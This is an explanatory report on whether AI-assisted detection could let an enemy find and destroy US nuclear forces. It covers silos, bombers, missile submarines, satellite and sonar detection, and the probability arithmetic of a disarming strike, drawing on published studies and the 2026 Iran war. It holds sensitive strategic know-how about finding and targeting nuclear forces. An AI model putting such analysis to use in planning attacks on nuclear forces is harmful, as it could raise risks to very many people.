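# AI and the survivability of US nuclear forces: detection, autonomous weapons and decoys

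## What keeps US nuclear forces able to strike back?

Survivability is the ability of nuclear forces to remain usable after an enemy attack. The United States has about 1,770 nuclear warheads deployed on missiles and at air bases, and its strategy for preventing nuclear war rests on the expectation that no enemy could destroy enough of them in time to prevent retaliation. A first strike is an attack that opens a nuclear war, here one aimed at the other side's nuclear forces. A second strike is retaliation by the forces that survive. A government has little reason to strike first if it expects a devastating second strike however it attacks.

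A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities. It can have modest aims, such as reducing the number of warheads the opponent can fire back. The most extreme form is a disarming strike, which leaves the victim unable to retaliate with unacceptable damage. Whether a strike counts as disarming therefore depends on how much damage is unacceptable, and nobody has fixed that amount. On the morning of a summit with the Chinese and Russian presidents in November 2026, Donald Trump said of nuclear weapons that "you only need about ten", according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). By that standard, an attacker who destroyed 99 percent of the deployed US warheads would still have failed, since 17 or 18 would remain.

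Artificial intelligence is relevant because the US weapons most likely to survive are those that are hard to find, and machine-learning software is good at picking faint patterns out of large amounts of data.

### The triad and its protections

The US nuclear force has three parts, together called the triad: land-based missiles, missile submarines and bombers. The fullest public count comes from the Federation of American Scientists, a research group whose staff update it every year. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, give these estimates for February 2026, with another 100 or so shorter-range bombs at European bases:

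| Part of the triad | Forces | Deployed warheads | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 400 missiles, 450 silos | 400 | Hardened silos, numbers, launch on warning |
| Missile submarines | 14 submarines, usually 8 to 10 at sea | About 970 | Concealment |
| Bombers | About 60 aircraft with nuclear missions | About 300, stored at bases | Dispersal |

More than half of the deployed warheads are on submarines. A missile submarine (SSBN) runs on a nuclear reactor, so it doesn't need to surface for air, and an average patrol lasts 77 days. Its Trident II missiles fly more than 12,000 kilometres, so the crew can hide in a very large stretch of ocean and still have their targets in range. Kristensen and colleagues think four or five submarines are on "hard alert" in their patrol areas at any time, and that another four or five could reach full alert within hours or days. Submarines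 in port can't hide, because the locations of the only two home ports, Bangor in Washington State and Kings Bay in Georgia, are public knowledge.

The at-sea figure is less certain than it appears. The same count gives 30 to 36 deterrent patrols a year, which at 77 days each averages six to eight submarines on patrol per day. Exercises and transits may account for the difference between that average and the at-sea figure. Eight is a reasonable number to use in calculations.

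The intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), by contrast, do not rely on hiding, because they all stand in fixed underground silos whose positions are public. Concrete and steel protect each missile from anything but a close hit, and the silos are far enough apart that an attacker has to aim at each one. Fifty of the 450 silos are empty but ready for use, and an attacker who cannot be sure which ones they are has to target them too. Assigning two warheads to every silo would take 900 warheads. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, put China's whole stockpile at about 600, so at present only Russia could attempt such an attack.

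Silos alone are not enough against a Russian attack on that scale, and the United States has long kept the option of launch on warning, which means firing missiles after an attack is detected but before it lands. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rethinking Land-Based Nuclear Missiles* (2020) traces the practice to improvements in Soviet missiles, which made the silos increasingly vulnerable. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and *A Cheaper Nuclear Sponge*, in War on the Rocks, estimates that the President would have less than 10 of those minutes to decide. False warnings have occurred, and some of them set off preparations to launch. Supporters of the silo force make two other arguments for it, that it compels an enemy to make an enormous attack on the US homeland and that it is a backstop in case the submarines ever become vulnerable. The strength of the backstop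 argument depends on the evidence about AI and submarine detection.

Bombers survive by moving away from the places an enemy is likely to target. In ordinary times they are vulnerable. The nuclear-capable squadrons are based at three sites, in North Dakota, Louisiana and Missouri, and their aircraft do not normally carry nuclear weapons, so an attack without warning could catch most of them on the ground. In a crisis the Air Force would load the bombers and spread them out. Since 2019 crews have practised moving between many smaller airfields, some of them in Canada, which increases the number of places an attacker must hit. Kristensen and colleagues note that this method fails against an enemy that has enough long-range weapons to hit many airfields at once, or that can find the aircraft faster than the Air Force can move them.

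Russia and China protect some of their ICBMs by putting them on trucks that can leave their garrisons and hide. The United States has no mobile ICBMs in service. It worked on mobile missiles in the 1980s but dropped them when the Cold War ended. In 2023 a commission set up by Congress recommended considering road-mobile ICBMs again. Better detection therefore threatens Russian and Chinese land-based forces in a way that it does not threaten the American one, which was never hidden. For the United States, the danger is mostly to submarines.

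### After New START

The United States arrived at these numbers under New START. According to NTI, the treaty limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in total. It expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

The public record since then shows preparations but no change in the deployed US force. Soon after the expiry, the Air Force said that if the President directed it, it could put several warheads on each Minuteman III, the current ICBM, and restore nuclear equipment to the 30 B-52 bombers that lack it. TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* adds that the government had laid out no specific plans to enlarge the arsenal. Congress has funded the reopening of submarine missile tubes that the Navy had closed to meet the treaty limits. In August,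 two senior Pentagon officials previewed a review of nuclear forces without saying whether the strategic force would grow, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). In late October, Balzer (2026) at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, was still arguing for adding warheads, in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads*. The joint statement from the November summit promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no limits.

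The treaty's inspections and data exchanges have ended, and the US government has published no totals of its own since May 2023, so outsiders might be slow to notice extra warheads.

Most of the increases under discussion would do little for survivability. Putting three warheads on a missile gives an attacker more reason to strike its silo without adding to the number of silos the attacker must hit. Reopening four tubes on each of 14 submarines would make room for 56 more missiles but add no submarines. The surviving forces could strike back harder, but no silo or submarine would be more likely to survive. The B-52s are a partial exception, because more nuclear bombers on more airfields would give an enemy more targets to destroy.

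The submarine fleet may shrink temporarily. The Navy plans to replace the Ohio class with 12 Columbia-class submarines, which should be much quieter because an electric motor will turn the propeller instead of noisy gears. The first is running 17 months late. Kristensen and colleagues report that the number of operational submarines will fall below 12 for about three years if the Navy extends the life of only one Ohio-class submarine.

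### The argument that hardening and hiding are wearing out

*The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), by the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, is the modern statement of the worry that a country can lose its secure second strike. Many strategists had treated that ability as permanent once achieved. Lieber and Press say that countries protect their nuclear forces by hardening them, concealing them and having plenty of them. Accurate guidance undermines hardening, because a warhead that lands close enough will destroy a silo however thick the concrete. Better sensing undermines concealment. Lieber and Press point to a wider range of sensors on more kinds of platform, longer and sharper observation, and faster transmission of the results. Arsenals have also shrunk since the Cold War, which leaves an attacker fewer targets to hit.

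Much of their evidence concerns what the United States could do to other countries' forces, including North Korea's mobile missiles. For the argument to apply to US forces, Russia or China would need sensors of comparable quality in waters where the US Navy has long operated. The thesis is also better supported on accuracy, which engineers can measure on a test range, than on detection, because it is much harder to establish from public sources whether anyone can find a quiet submarine in the open ocean.

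### Find, identify, track, strike

To destroy a weapon that moves or hides, an attacker has to complete four steps. First, a sensor has to pick up a trace of the weapon, such as a sound, a wake or a radar return. Second, the attacker has to identify the source of the trace, for example as a missile submarine and not a whale, a freighter or another kind of submarine. Decoys, which are objects or signals made to be mistaken for the real thing, are meant to prevent this identification. Third, the attacker has to track the target until a weapon can reach it. Fourth, the attacker has to strike it.

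An attacker has to keep tracking a submarine after finding it, because even a certain detection soon loses its value. Suppose a submarine moves at 10 kilometres an hour. An hour after the last contact, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 310 square kilometres. After a day, the circle covers about 181,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of North Dakota. An attacker who wants to disarm the United States also needs good tracks on every submarine at about the same time, because the first explosion would alert the rest.

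The steps weigh differently on each part of the triad. With silos the attacker finished the first three decades ago and only the strike is left. With bombers the bases are known, and the contest is over time: whether weapons arrive before the aircraft leave, and whether anyone can follow them to their next airfield. Submarines present all four problems. (An attacker could also leave the weapons alone and try to cut the command network that carries the launch order, which raises separate difficulties.)

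AI could help an attacker in three places:

- **Reading sensor data.** Underwater microphones, satellites and radars produce far more data than human analysts can go through. Software that sorts it could help with finding, identifying and tracking.
- **Steering autonomous vehicles.** Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so an operator on shore cannot steer a submerged drone in real time. A drone that is going to search for a submarine or stay behind it has to make its own decisions.
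- **Speeding up weapons research.** AI that helps engineers design better sensors, guidance systems or missiles could improve every step, including the strike on silos. The effect is indirect and slower to arrive.

The defender can use all three tools too. The US Navy can use them to find out what makes its submarines detectable and to make them quieter.

### The arithmetic of eight submarines

Suppose eight submarines are at sea, and an attacker destroys each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all eight is *p*⁸. An average submarine carries about 90 warheads, so the expected number of surviving warheads is 8 × (1 − *p*) × 90.

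| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance of destroying all eight | Average number surviving | Average warheads surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.004 | 4 | 360 |
| 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.8 | 72 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 7 |

An attacker who is 90 percent effective against each submarine, which would be an extraordinary feat, is still more likely than not to miss at least one. The last column gives averages, but the warheads on a submarine survive or are lost together. At 99 percent effectiveness, the average is about seven surviving warheads, but the attacker actually has about a 92 percent chance of facing no retaliation from the sea and about an 8 percent chance of facing 90 warheads or more, most of them with at least six times the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb.

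Destroying all eight submarines is harder still because *p* is the product of the chances of finding, identifying, tracking and striking a submarine. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, *p* is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and the chance of destroying all eight drops to about 3 percent. For *p* to reach 0.9 with equally reliable steps, each has to work more than 97 percent of the time. However much one step improves, *p* cannot exceed the chance of success at the weakest of the others.

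An attacker is more likely to destroy every US submarine at sea when there are fewer of them. If *p* is 0.9, the chance of destroying them all is 53 percent with six at sea and 35 percent with ten. The late delivery of the Columbia class matters because it could reduce the number at sea.

The most questionable assumption is that each submarine's chance of survival is independent of the others'. US missile submarines share a design, and their crews follow similar procedures, so a sensing method that exposed one might well expose all of them. If a new technique had a 90 percent chance of working against the whole fleet and a 10 percent chance of working against none of it, each submarine would still face a 90 percent chance of destruction, as in the table, but the chance of losing all eight would be 90 percent instead of 43 percent. The attacker would have difficulty finding out beforehand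 whether the technique worked, because testing it against one or two submarines in peacetime might alert the US Navy.

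## Can AI recognise a weapon it has rarely seen?

Identification is difficult when the target is rare and similar harmless objects are common. Most of the published debate about AI and identification concerns truck-mounted mobile missile launchers, which Russia and China have but the United States does not. It is still relevant to US forces because an enemy searching for submarines must also pick out a few targets from a very large number of other things. Air forces have also hunted mobile launchers several times in war, which provides further evidence.

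### The 2019 exchange

The argument began with two essays in War on the Rocks in the autumn of 2019. One was *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?* by Rafael Loss, who worked at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and Joseph Johnson, a doctoral student in computer science (Loss and Johnson, 2019). They argued that image-recognition software would not become accurate enough for a disarming strike. They thought it would need to be nearly perfect, because the prospect of even one surviving warhead would make a leader hesitate.

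Loss and Johnson's first reason was a lack of training data. Image-recognition software learns from labelled pictures, and there are far more pictures of commercial trucks than of missile launchers. Suppose a training set contains 9,990 trucks and 10 launchers. Software that calls everything a truck is right 99.9 percent of the time, so training that rewards overall accuracy can produce software that misses launchers. Engineers can add synthetic pictures of launchers, such as altered copies of the real ones, but Loss and Johnson expected the software to then flag trucks that resembled the synthetic launchers.

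Second, Loss and Johnson thought software was poor at inferring what a vehicle is for from its visible features, which people can often do. The shape of a truck doesn't necessarily show whether it carries a nuclear missile. They also argued from machine-learning theory that the memory and computing time needed rise steeply as images get sharper, that no algorithm is best at every task, and that some error always remains. Finally, the enemy will disguise its launchers, and the attacker cannot rehearse against the real ones.

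Kallenborn (2019), in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, accepted these limits but found little reassurance in them, because no military would rely on the software alone. Analysts can compare a suspicious image with other pictures of the area, or send a drone for a closer look. Spies may learn where the launchers are supposed to go. Drones can also collect the missing training data, and Kallenborn cited news reports of unidentified drones over the submarine base at Bangor. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether an adversary has enough data, because governments keep their collection secret. Kallenborn feared a brief "window of opportunity" for a strike rather than a day-to-day danger to nuclear forces, and suggested more decoys as one remedy.

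Both sides expected AI to help an attacker somewhat. They disagreed about whether people and other sensors could raise recognition from good to the near-perfect level that a disarming strike needs.

### Hunting launchers in Iraq and Iran

*Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Loss 2019) develops the sceptical case at greater length. It starts from a fictional Korean crisis that Lieber and Press had used to show how exposed mobile missiles have become. Lieber and Press calculated that 20 radar satellites could cover at least 90 percent of North Korea's roads on as many as 50 passes a day, and that eight well-placed drones could watch about 97 percent of the road network continuously. Loss objects that this treats a launcher as found once it appears in an image, although an analyst or a program still has to recognise it, and every extra sensor produces more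 images to check.

His main evidence is the 1991 Gulf War. The US-led coalition flew about 1,500 air strikes in 43 days against Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. The official Gulf War Air Power Survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. It concluded that most, if not all, of the objects hit were decoys, tanker trucks and other things with signatures like a launcher's. A signature is the heat, radar return or other trace by which a sensor recognises an object.

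Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, fifteen US intelligence agencies and military commands prepared for another Scud hunt. They mapped the roads and hiding places that launchers might use and marked zones to attack. No Scuds appeared, so the preparations were never tested. Loss thinks US forces would probably have done better than in 1991.

The 1991 hunt predates armed drones and modern machine learning. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats Israel's June 2025 campaign against Iran as a closer guide to an attack on nuclear forces, because Israel had much more at stake than the coalition had in 1991 and had prepared for years. Israel claims to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force. Iran fired 150 missiles in its first two waves of retaliation and only tens in the next waves. But Israel controlled the air. According to FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025),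 Iran's weak air defences left the launchers exposed as they came out of their underground bases. CSIS acknowledges that the United States could not count on such control in a war with China.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 was a larger test, and this time AI helped with the targeting. US forces used the Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence and command. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month.

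The launchers were still hard to eliminate. The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026) describes crews hiding them in barns, in thickets and under bridges, and coming under threat within minutes of leaving cover. About two weeks into the war, Israeli officials said roughly two-thirds of the launchers had been destroyed, but according to The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026), that figure had barely changed in a week of heavy bombing. In a CNN report that KQ2 carried, sources familiar with US intelligence said Iranian crews were managing to fire and then move, which made them hard to track.

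Estimates of the final result differ widely:

- After a month, US intelligence thought about half of the launchers were intact, while Israeli officials said that about a quarter still worked, leaving out buried ones, according to Ynet's *US intelligence*.
- Israel's count at the end of the campaign was about 330 of 470 launchers destroyed or disabled. About 100 of those were only trapped behind bombed tunnel entrances, as Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. officials say Iran retains significant military capability despite heavy losses* explains, and Iran has begun digging.
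- FDD (2026), a think tank in Washington, put the loss at approximately half.
- Israel National News cites a US assessment that Iran kept about 75 percent of its mobile launchers.

Even by Israel's count, 140 launchers survived about 40 days of attack by two advanced air forces. A disarming strike on a nuclear power would have to succeed almost at once. In *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, the blogger secretaryrofdefenserock sees the same pattern in the Allied campaign against German V-weapons in 1943–45 and in the Scud hunt, and argues that the task may be inherently difficult.

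The 2026 war is hard to interpret as a test of AI, though, because many launchers survived in tunnels that the attackers knew about but could not get into. Better recognition would not have destroyed those launchers. The attackers' disagreement over how many launchers were left is more informative. Some of it comes from different ways of counting buried launchers, but a government planning a disarming strike would need to know the number, and the attackers could not agree on it after weeks of watching.

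### The arithmetic of rare targets

Much of the 2019 dispute depends on false alarms. Suppose a country has a million vehicles, 100 of which are missile launchers, and a detector correctly classifies 99 percent of the launchers and 99 percent of the other vehicles. It flags 99 launchers. Its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless objects it wrongly flags, is 1 percent, so it also flags 9,999 of the other 999,900 vehicles. The attacker has a list of about 10,100 vehicles, fewer than 1 percent of which are launchers.

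If the attacker adds a second check of the same quality, whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, and keeps only the vehicles that both flag, the list shrinks to about 98 launchers and 100 other vehicles. This supports Kallenborn, since one extra look by an analyst or a drone is enough to make the list manageable. Narrowing the search works about as well. If good intelligence places all the launchers in an area with only 10,000 vehicles, the first detector alone flags 99 launchers and 99 other vehicles.

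The same numbers support Loss and Johnson. The second check removed almost all the false alarms but also missed another launcher. An attacker can instead keep everything that either check flags, which catches more launchers but brings back the false alarms. The table gives the results for several rules, assuming all errors are independent.

| A vehicle stays on the list if | Launchers on the list | Other vehicles on the list | Chance that no launcher is missing |
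|---|---|---|---|
| One check flags it | 99 | 9,999 | 37% |
| Both of two checks flag it | 98 | 100 | 13% |
| Either of two checks flags it | Almost 100 | 19,898 | 99% |
| At least two of three checks flag it | Almost 100 | 298 | 97% |

The last row is a problem for Loss and Johnson. Three checks, each far from perfect, would together give the attacker a 97 percent chance of listing every launcher, though the list would also include about 300 harmless vehicles. If the errors really were independent, a few more checks would make the list nearly perfect. The claim that some error always remains is true, but it doesn't establish how large the error is.

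In practice, separate checks often make the same errors. The same tarpaulin may fool both the software and an analyst who studies the same photograph. A different kind of sensor helps, but the tanker trucks of 1991 resembled launchers in both infrared and radar. If one in ten of the 9,999 false alarms in the example looks like a launcher on every available sensor, about 1,000 false targets will stay on the list however many times the attacker checks. Different sensors often miss the same launchers too, because a launcher under a bridge is hidden from every camera and radar overhead.

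The most independent checks don't depend on what the vehicle looks like. A human source might report where a unit has gone, an intercepted radio message might reveal its position, or a drone might follow a launcher continuously from its garrison. Kallenborn is right that these methods can make up for weak image recognition. But to support a disarming strike, they would have to cover nearly every launcher at once.

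### Watching from orbit

Satellites are the obvious way to watch a country whose airspace is closed, and *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) examines how closely they could do so. The company Planet operates 21 SkySat satellites, which together can photograph a place about six times a day at a resolution of half a metre. Planet intends to raise this to as many as 30 times a day. If the photographs were evenly spaced in time, a truck moving at 50 kilometres an hour could travel 200 kilometres between them at the present rate and 40 kilometres at the planned one.

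Cameras in orbit also need daylight and fairly clear skies, and over land they have both only about 30 percent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked the hourly weather for 2021 at two US submarine bases, Bangor and Kings Bay, and two US bomber bases, Minot and Whiteman. All four were visible at once in only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours.

Radar works at night and through cloud, but it was long too expensive. A 2007 Congressional Budget Office study of radar satellites for tracking mobile launchers found that imaging a given area 75 percent of the time at one-metre resolution would take 88 satellites, with each additional one costing about $1 billion. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5–10 million apiece, with a resolution as fine as 25 centimetres, but each can survey only about a hundredth of the area that one of the 2007 designs could. On these rough figures,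 the cost of surveying a square kilometre has fallen by no more than half, not counting savings on launch. The clearer gain is that many small satellites can pass over a place more often. Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

Someone would still have to find the launchers in all that imagery, and on this point Fetter and Sankaran's view is close to Loss and Johnson's. They estimate that a false-alarm rate of only 0.01 percent could produce about 100 false targets for every true one. That implies about a million other vehicles for each launcher, as in a country with 100 million vehicles and 100 launchers. Disguise would make the launchers even harder to identify. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile whose launcher looked from the outside exactly like a common articulated lorry, so even the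 sharpest satellite picture would not have shown a difference.

Software can also overestimate its own reliability. Fetter and Sankaran describe a US Air Force experiment with a target-recognition program trained to spot a single surface-to-surface missile seen at a slant. Testers then gave it data from a sensor looking almost straight down at several missiles. The program was right about 25 percent of the time, but its own estimate of its success rate was 90 percent. A leader who trusted that estimate might order a strike that had no chance of disarming the enemy. More realistic tests would help, but an adversary may never show all its disguises in peacetime, and it may also have ways to attack the detection model.

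Even a correctly identified launcher may move before a weapon arrives. Long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to reach their targets, and the United States does not equip its nuclear missiles to receive new target information in flight. An attacker could instead spread warheads over everywhere the launcher might have gone. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take between several and a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen if it can choose among roads or leave them. Each false alarm would use up as many warheads as a real launcher. In the two-check example, the list had 198 vehicles. At six warheads each, they would take almost 1,200, about two-thirds of all the warheads the United States has deployed.

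CSIS modelled a US strike in the 2030s on a larger Chinese mobile force already on high alert. It found that at most 22 launchers would survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads. This would be a very severe loss for China, but the remaining warheads, at 425 kilotons each, could still devastate many American cities.

### Learning from a few examples

The most outdated claim from 2019 is that software cannot learn much from a few examples. Developers now start with a large model that has learned general visual patterns from huge numbers of images, then adapt it to the rare object. Google's *Earth AI* (2025) describes a two-stage design. A large detector searches satellite images for objects that match a verbal description, and a small classifier, trained on a few examples of the object, sorts the results. The classifier helps when the description is ambiguous.

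*Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) tested how few examples a model needs to learn to interpret satellite images. The researchers automatically rewarded the model when its answers satisfied simple rules, so they didn't need to write detailed captions for training. The model sometimes learned the quirks of a single example, but with 8 to 32 examples it improved steadily across tasks. Pointing to the right place in an image remained the hardest task, although the training helped there too.

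Results on military images are weaker. Lai, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *RRS-10K*, a project led from China's National University of Defense Technology, assembled 10,738 satellite images of launch sites, radar stations, ports, airfields and other military scenes in 24 countries. They tested 43 general-purpose models that handle both images and text, without giving them any examples first, and nine specialised models that outline objects. The best average score among the general-purpose models was 71 percent, for Google's Gemini-3-Flash. The scores varied a great deal by task:

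| Task | Best score | Average of the 43 models |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the type of site | 88% | 54% |
| Count objects | 64% | 41% |
| Infer what a facility is for | 67% | 29% |
| Mark where a described object is | 50% | 5% |

The 29 percent score for inferring a facility's purpose is close to the 25 percent expected from guessing on a four-option question, the most common format in the test. This suggests that Loss and Johnson's point about inference still applied in 2026. The scores for marking objects are harder to trust. Gemini-3-Flash, the best model overall, scored exactly zero, possibly because it gave coordinates in the wrong format. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored highest, but Lai and colleagues had used it to draft the object descriptions.

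The test probably understates what a military attacker could do. An air force would train its own software on its own images rather than rely on a general-purpose model not trained for such scenes, and newer models have appeared since the test. But the test was also easy in one respect, because its images mostly show fixed sites, while a launcher crew in wartime tries to disguise or hide its vehicle.

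The shortage of training images therefore remains, but it is less of an obstacle. Lai and colleagues say that military images are scarce and expensive to label, yet they collected more than 10,000 from public sources and commercial satellite companies. None of these three projects shows whether synthetic pictures of launchers would cause the false alarms that Loss and Johnson predicted.

Their arguments from theory were weaker to begin with. They illustrated how fast computing demands can grow with the travelling salesman problem, in which the number of possible routes rises astronomically as cities are added. Searching for launchers is different because software can examine a country one small square at a time, so doubling the area roughly doubles the work. It also matters little that no algorithm is best at every task, since an attacker needs only one that is good at finding launchers.

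The premises about the enemy and the lack of rehearsal have held up best. Even a model that recognised every undisguised launcher could not detect one in a tunnel, and its owner could not measure its accuracy against disguises that the other side has never shown.

Few aircraft could be mistaken for a B-52, so an enemy looking for dispersed US bombers would mostly need to see the right airfield at the right moment. A US missile submarine is also recognisable while leaving port on the surface, and Kallenborn points out that a sighting off Bangor greatly reduces the area to search. That advantage fades within days, because the submarine could be anywhere in a growing area. Once it has dived deep, photographs no longer help, and the enemy has to pick out its sound or some other faint trace from everything else in the sea.

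## Can AI-assisted sensors find missile submarines at sea?

Seawater blocks most of the signals used to detect objects on land. Light fades within a few hundred metres even in clear water, and radar waves barely get below the surface. But sound can travel for hundreds of kilometres, and a submarine cannot avoid making some, so navies search for submerged submarines mainly with sonar. Passive sonar detects the submarine's own noise, while active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and detects the echo.

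### The passive sonar equation

Engineers use the passive sonar equation to work out whether a listener will hear a submarine. Its terms are in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which adding 3 about doubles the power and adding 10 multiplies it by ten.

Signal excess = source level − transmission loss − background noise + array gain − detection threshold

- **Source level** is the loudness of the submarine, as if measured from one metre away.
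- **Transmission loss** is how much the sound weakens on its way to the listener.
- **Background noise** is the sound of ships, waves, rain and animals in the same range of frequencies.
- **Array gain** is the benefit of combining many underwater microphones, so that sound from one direction adds up and noise from other directions partly cancels.
- **Detection threshold** is how far the signal must stand out from the remaining noise before the system reports a submarine, given the false-alarm rate its users will accept.

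When the signal excess is zero, the listener has about an even chance of detecting the submarine, and the chance rises as the excess increases. *Passive Searching Simulation and Optimization of Dipping Sonar for Anti-submarine Helicopter* (Li, Zhao and Du, 2015) uses the equation this way to estimate how well a sonar lowered from a helicopter would perform.

As an example with invented round numbers, suppose the source level is 120 decibels, the noise is 60, the array gain is 25 and the threshold is 5. The listener can then hear the submarine as long as the sound loses no more than 120 − 60 + 25 − 5 = 80 decibels on the way. Sound that spreads equally in all directions loses 20 × log₁₀(distance in metres) decibels, which reaches 80 at 10 kilometres.

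AI can improve only the array gain and the detection threshold, not the loudness of the submarine or the sea. It might increase the array gain by combining the microphones' signals better, or lower the detection threshold by recognising a fainter pattern in the noise.

### What a few decibels buy

If better software lowers the threshold in the example by 3 decibels, the range grows from 10 to 14 kilometres and the area the sensor covers doubles. The gain can be larger, because sound at sea often gets trapped in a layer of water, or between the surface and the seabed. It then spreads mostly sideways and fades more slowly, so a 3-decibel improvement can double the range.

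The table starts from a range of 10 kilometres in both cases. It also gives the number of fixed sensors needed to cover 30 million square kilometres, a round figure for the tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean open to US missile submarines. The count ignores overlaps in sensor coverage and sound absorbed by the water.

| Improvement in processing | Range, sound spreading in all directions | Sensors needed | Range, sound trapped in a layer | Sensors needed |
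|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 km | 95,000 | 10 km | 95,000 |
| 3 decibels | 14 km | 48,000 | 20 km | 24,000 |
| 6 decibels | 20 km | 24,000 | 40 km | 6,000 |
| 10 decibels | 32 km | 9,500 | 100 km | 950 |

A rich country could conceivably build a network of 950 sensors, so it matters whether a 10-decibel gain is realistic. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, doubts that better processing will make up for quieter submarines. Longer arrays and longer listening times help separate a signal from noise, but the ocean distorts sound over distance and time, which limits how much they can help. Making a submarine 3 decibels quieter also cancels a 3-decibel gain in processing.

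Natural variation in sea conditions is larger than any of the improvements in the table. Stefanick cites measurements in the deep South China Sea in which noise changed by a factor of 100, or 20 decibels, between winter and summer. East of Hainan, transmission loss changed by 20 to 30 decibels with small changes in direction. Conditions in the deep open ocean are usually less erratic than over a continental slope, but a sensor's range there still depends on the season and the weather. The long-term trend may favour submarines. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming is shortening acoustic detection ranges in most of the areas it studied.

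Estimates for real equipment vary just as widely. In a Chinese study of the Miyako Strait, near Okinawa, the estimated range at which US systems could hear a slow-moving Chinese submarine was 1 to 6 kilometres for an array towed behind a ship and 5 to 63 kilometres for a very large array on the seabed. US missile submarines are probably quieter, so the ranges for them should be shorter.

Hearing a submarine also does not reveal exactly where it is. According to Finabel (2026), the best seabed arrays of SOSUS, the American Cold War listening network, could locate a submarine only to within a radius of about 97 kilometres. Patrol aircraft then had to search nearly 30,000 square kilometres, an area about the size of Belgium.

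### Searching an ocean

Stefanick considers a search much easier than the one the United States' enemies face. Ten attack submarines look for five missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres, roughly the size of the waters where Russia or China keeps its missile submarines. Each searcher moves at 10 kilometres an hour, detects everything within 10 kilometres and never has a false alarm. It therefore sweeps 200 square kilometres an hour, and the ten cover the area in about 63 days.

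If the missile submarines stayed still, the searchers would find all five, but a moving submarine can enter water they have already covered. The chance of having found a given submarine after *t* days is therefore about 1 − e^(−*t*/63), which never quite reaches 100 percent. It reaches 95 percent after about 180 days, when the chance of having found all five is 77 percent. After 60 days, the chance of having found all five is about 10 percent.

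US submarines have about ten times as much room, so the 63 days become about 625. Over a 77-day patrol, ten searchers would have a 12 percent chance of finding any particular submarine. Their chance of finding all eight at sea would be about one in 30 million. Better processing improves those odds as follows:

| Detection range | Chance of finding one submarine in 77 days | Chance of finding all eight |
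|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 12% | 1 in 30 million |
| 20 km | 22% | 1 in 190,000 |
| 100 km | 71% | 6% |

Even the odds in the last row fall well short of what a disarming strike would require. The 6 percent is the chance of detecting every submarine at least once during the 77 days, and the early contacts would be useless by the time the last submarine was detected.

Ten times as many searchers would give an attacker the same improvement as ten times the range. But that would take 100 quiet attack submarines, and the US Navy had only 50 in 2022. Good intelligence about where the missile submarines patrol would be a cheaper way to improve the search, because it would shrink the area.

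### AI applied to passive sonar

In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) surveys the technologies most often expected to expose submarines and concludes that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection, that the improvement is incremental, and that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

AI will probably improve detection somewhat. Sidharth Kaushal, a naval analyst at the British think tank RUSI, argues in Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2024) that navies already have plenty of good sensors and that the difficulty is sorting through more data than people can manage. Software can monitor every microphone constantly, pick out the steady hum of machinery, and discard sounds that match known ships or whales.

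The published results are modest. Stefanick reports that neural networks detect submarines best when engineers combine them with models of ocean physics and older signal-processing methods. With enough training data, they classify sounds better than conventional software does. Their performance still drops as the signal weakens relative to background noise, and nobody has published a thorough test of how well they work in places or seasons they weren't trained on. An adversary may also have few recordings of a US missile submarine on patrol, just as Loss and Johnson described a shortage of pictures of missile launchers.

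False alarms are a worse problem at sea than on land, because a sonar network constantly checks its data for signs of a submarine. If it runs a million checks an hour and wrongly reports a submarine in one of every 10,000, that means 100 false alarms an hour, or 2,400 a day, in a search for about eight submarines.

The attacker then has to turn detections into tracks. Tracking software links successive detections that could have come from one moving object, but false detections can also line up by chance and produce a track that looks just like a real one. Stefanick points out that above a certain density of false alarms, which varies by system, a tracking program fails even with unlimited computing power. AI might help by reducing the false alarms.

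One promising method is to pool the raw data from many sensors before deciding whether anything is there. Sounds too faint for any one sensor to report may then add up to a detection, with fewer false tracks. But the sensors must send a lot of data. A seabed cable can carry it, while a free-floating sensor in the middle of the Pacific has to use a much slower link.

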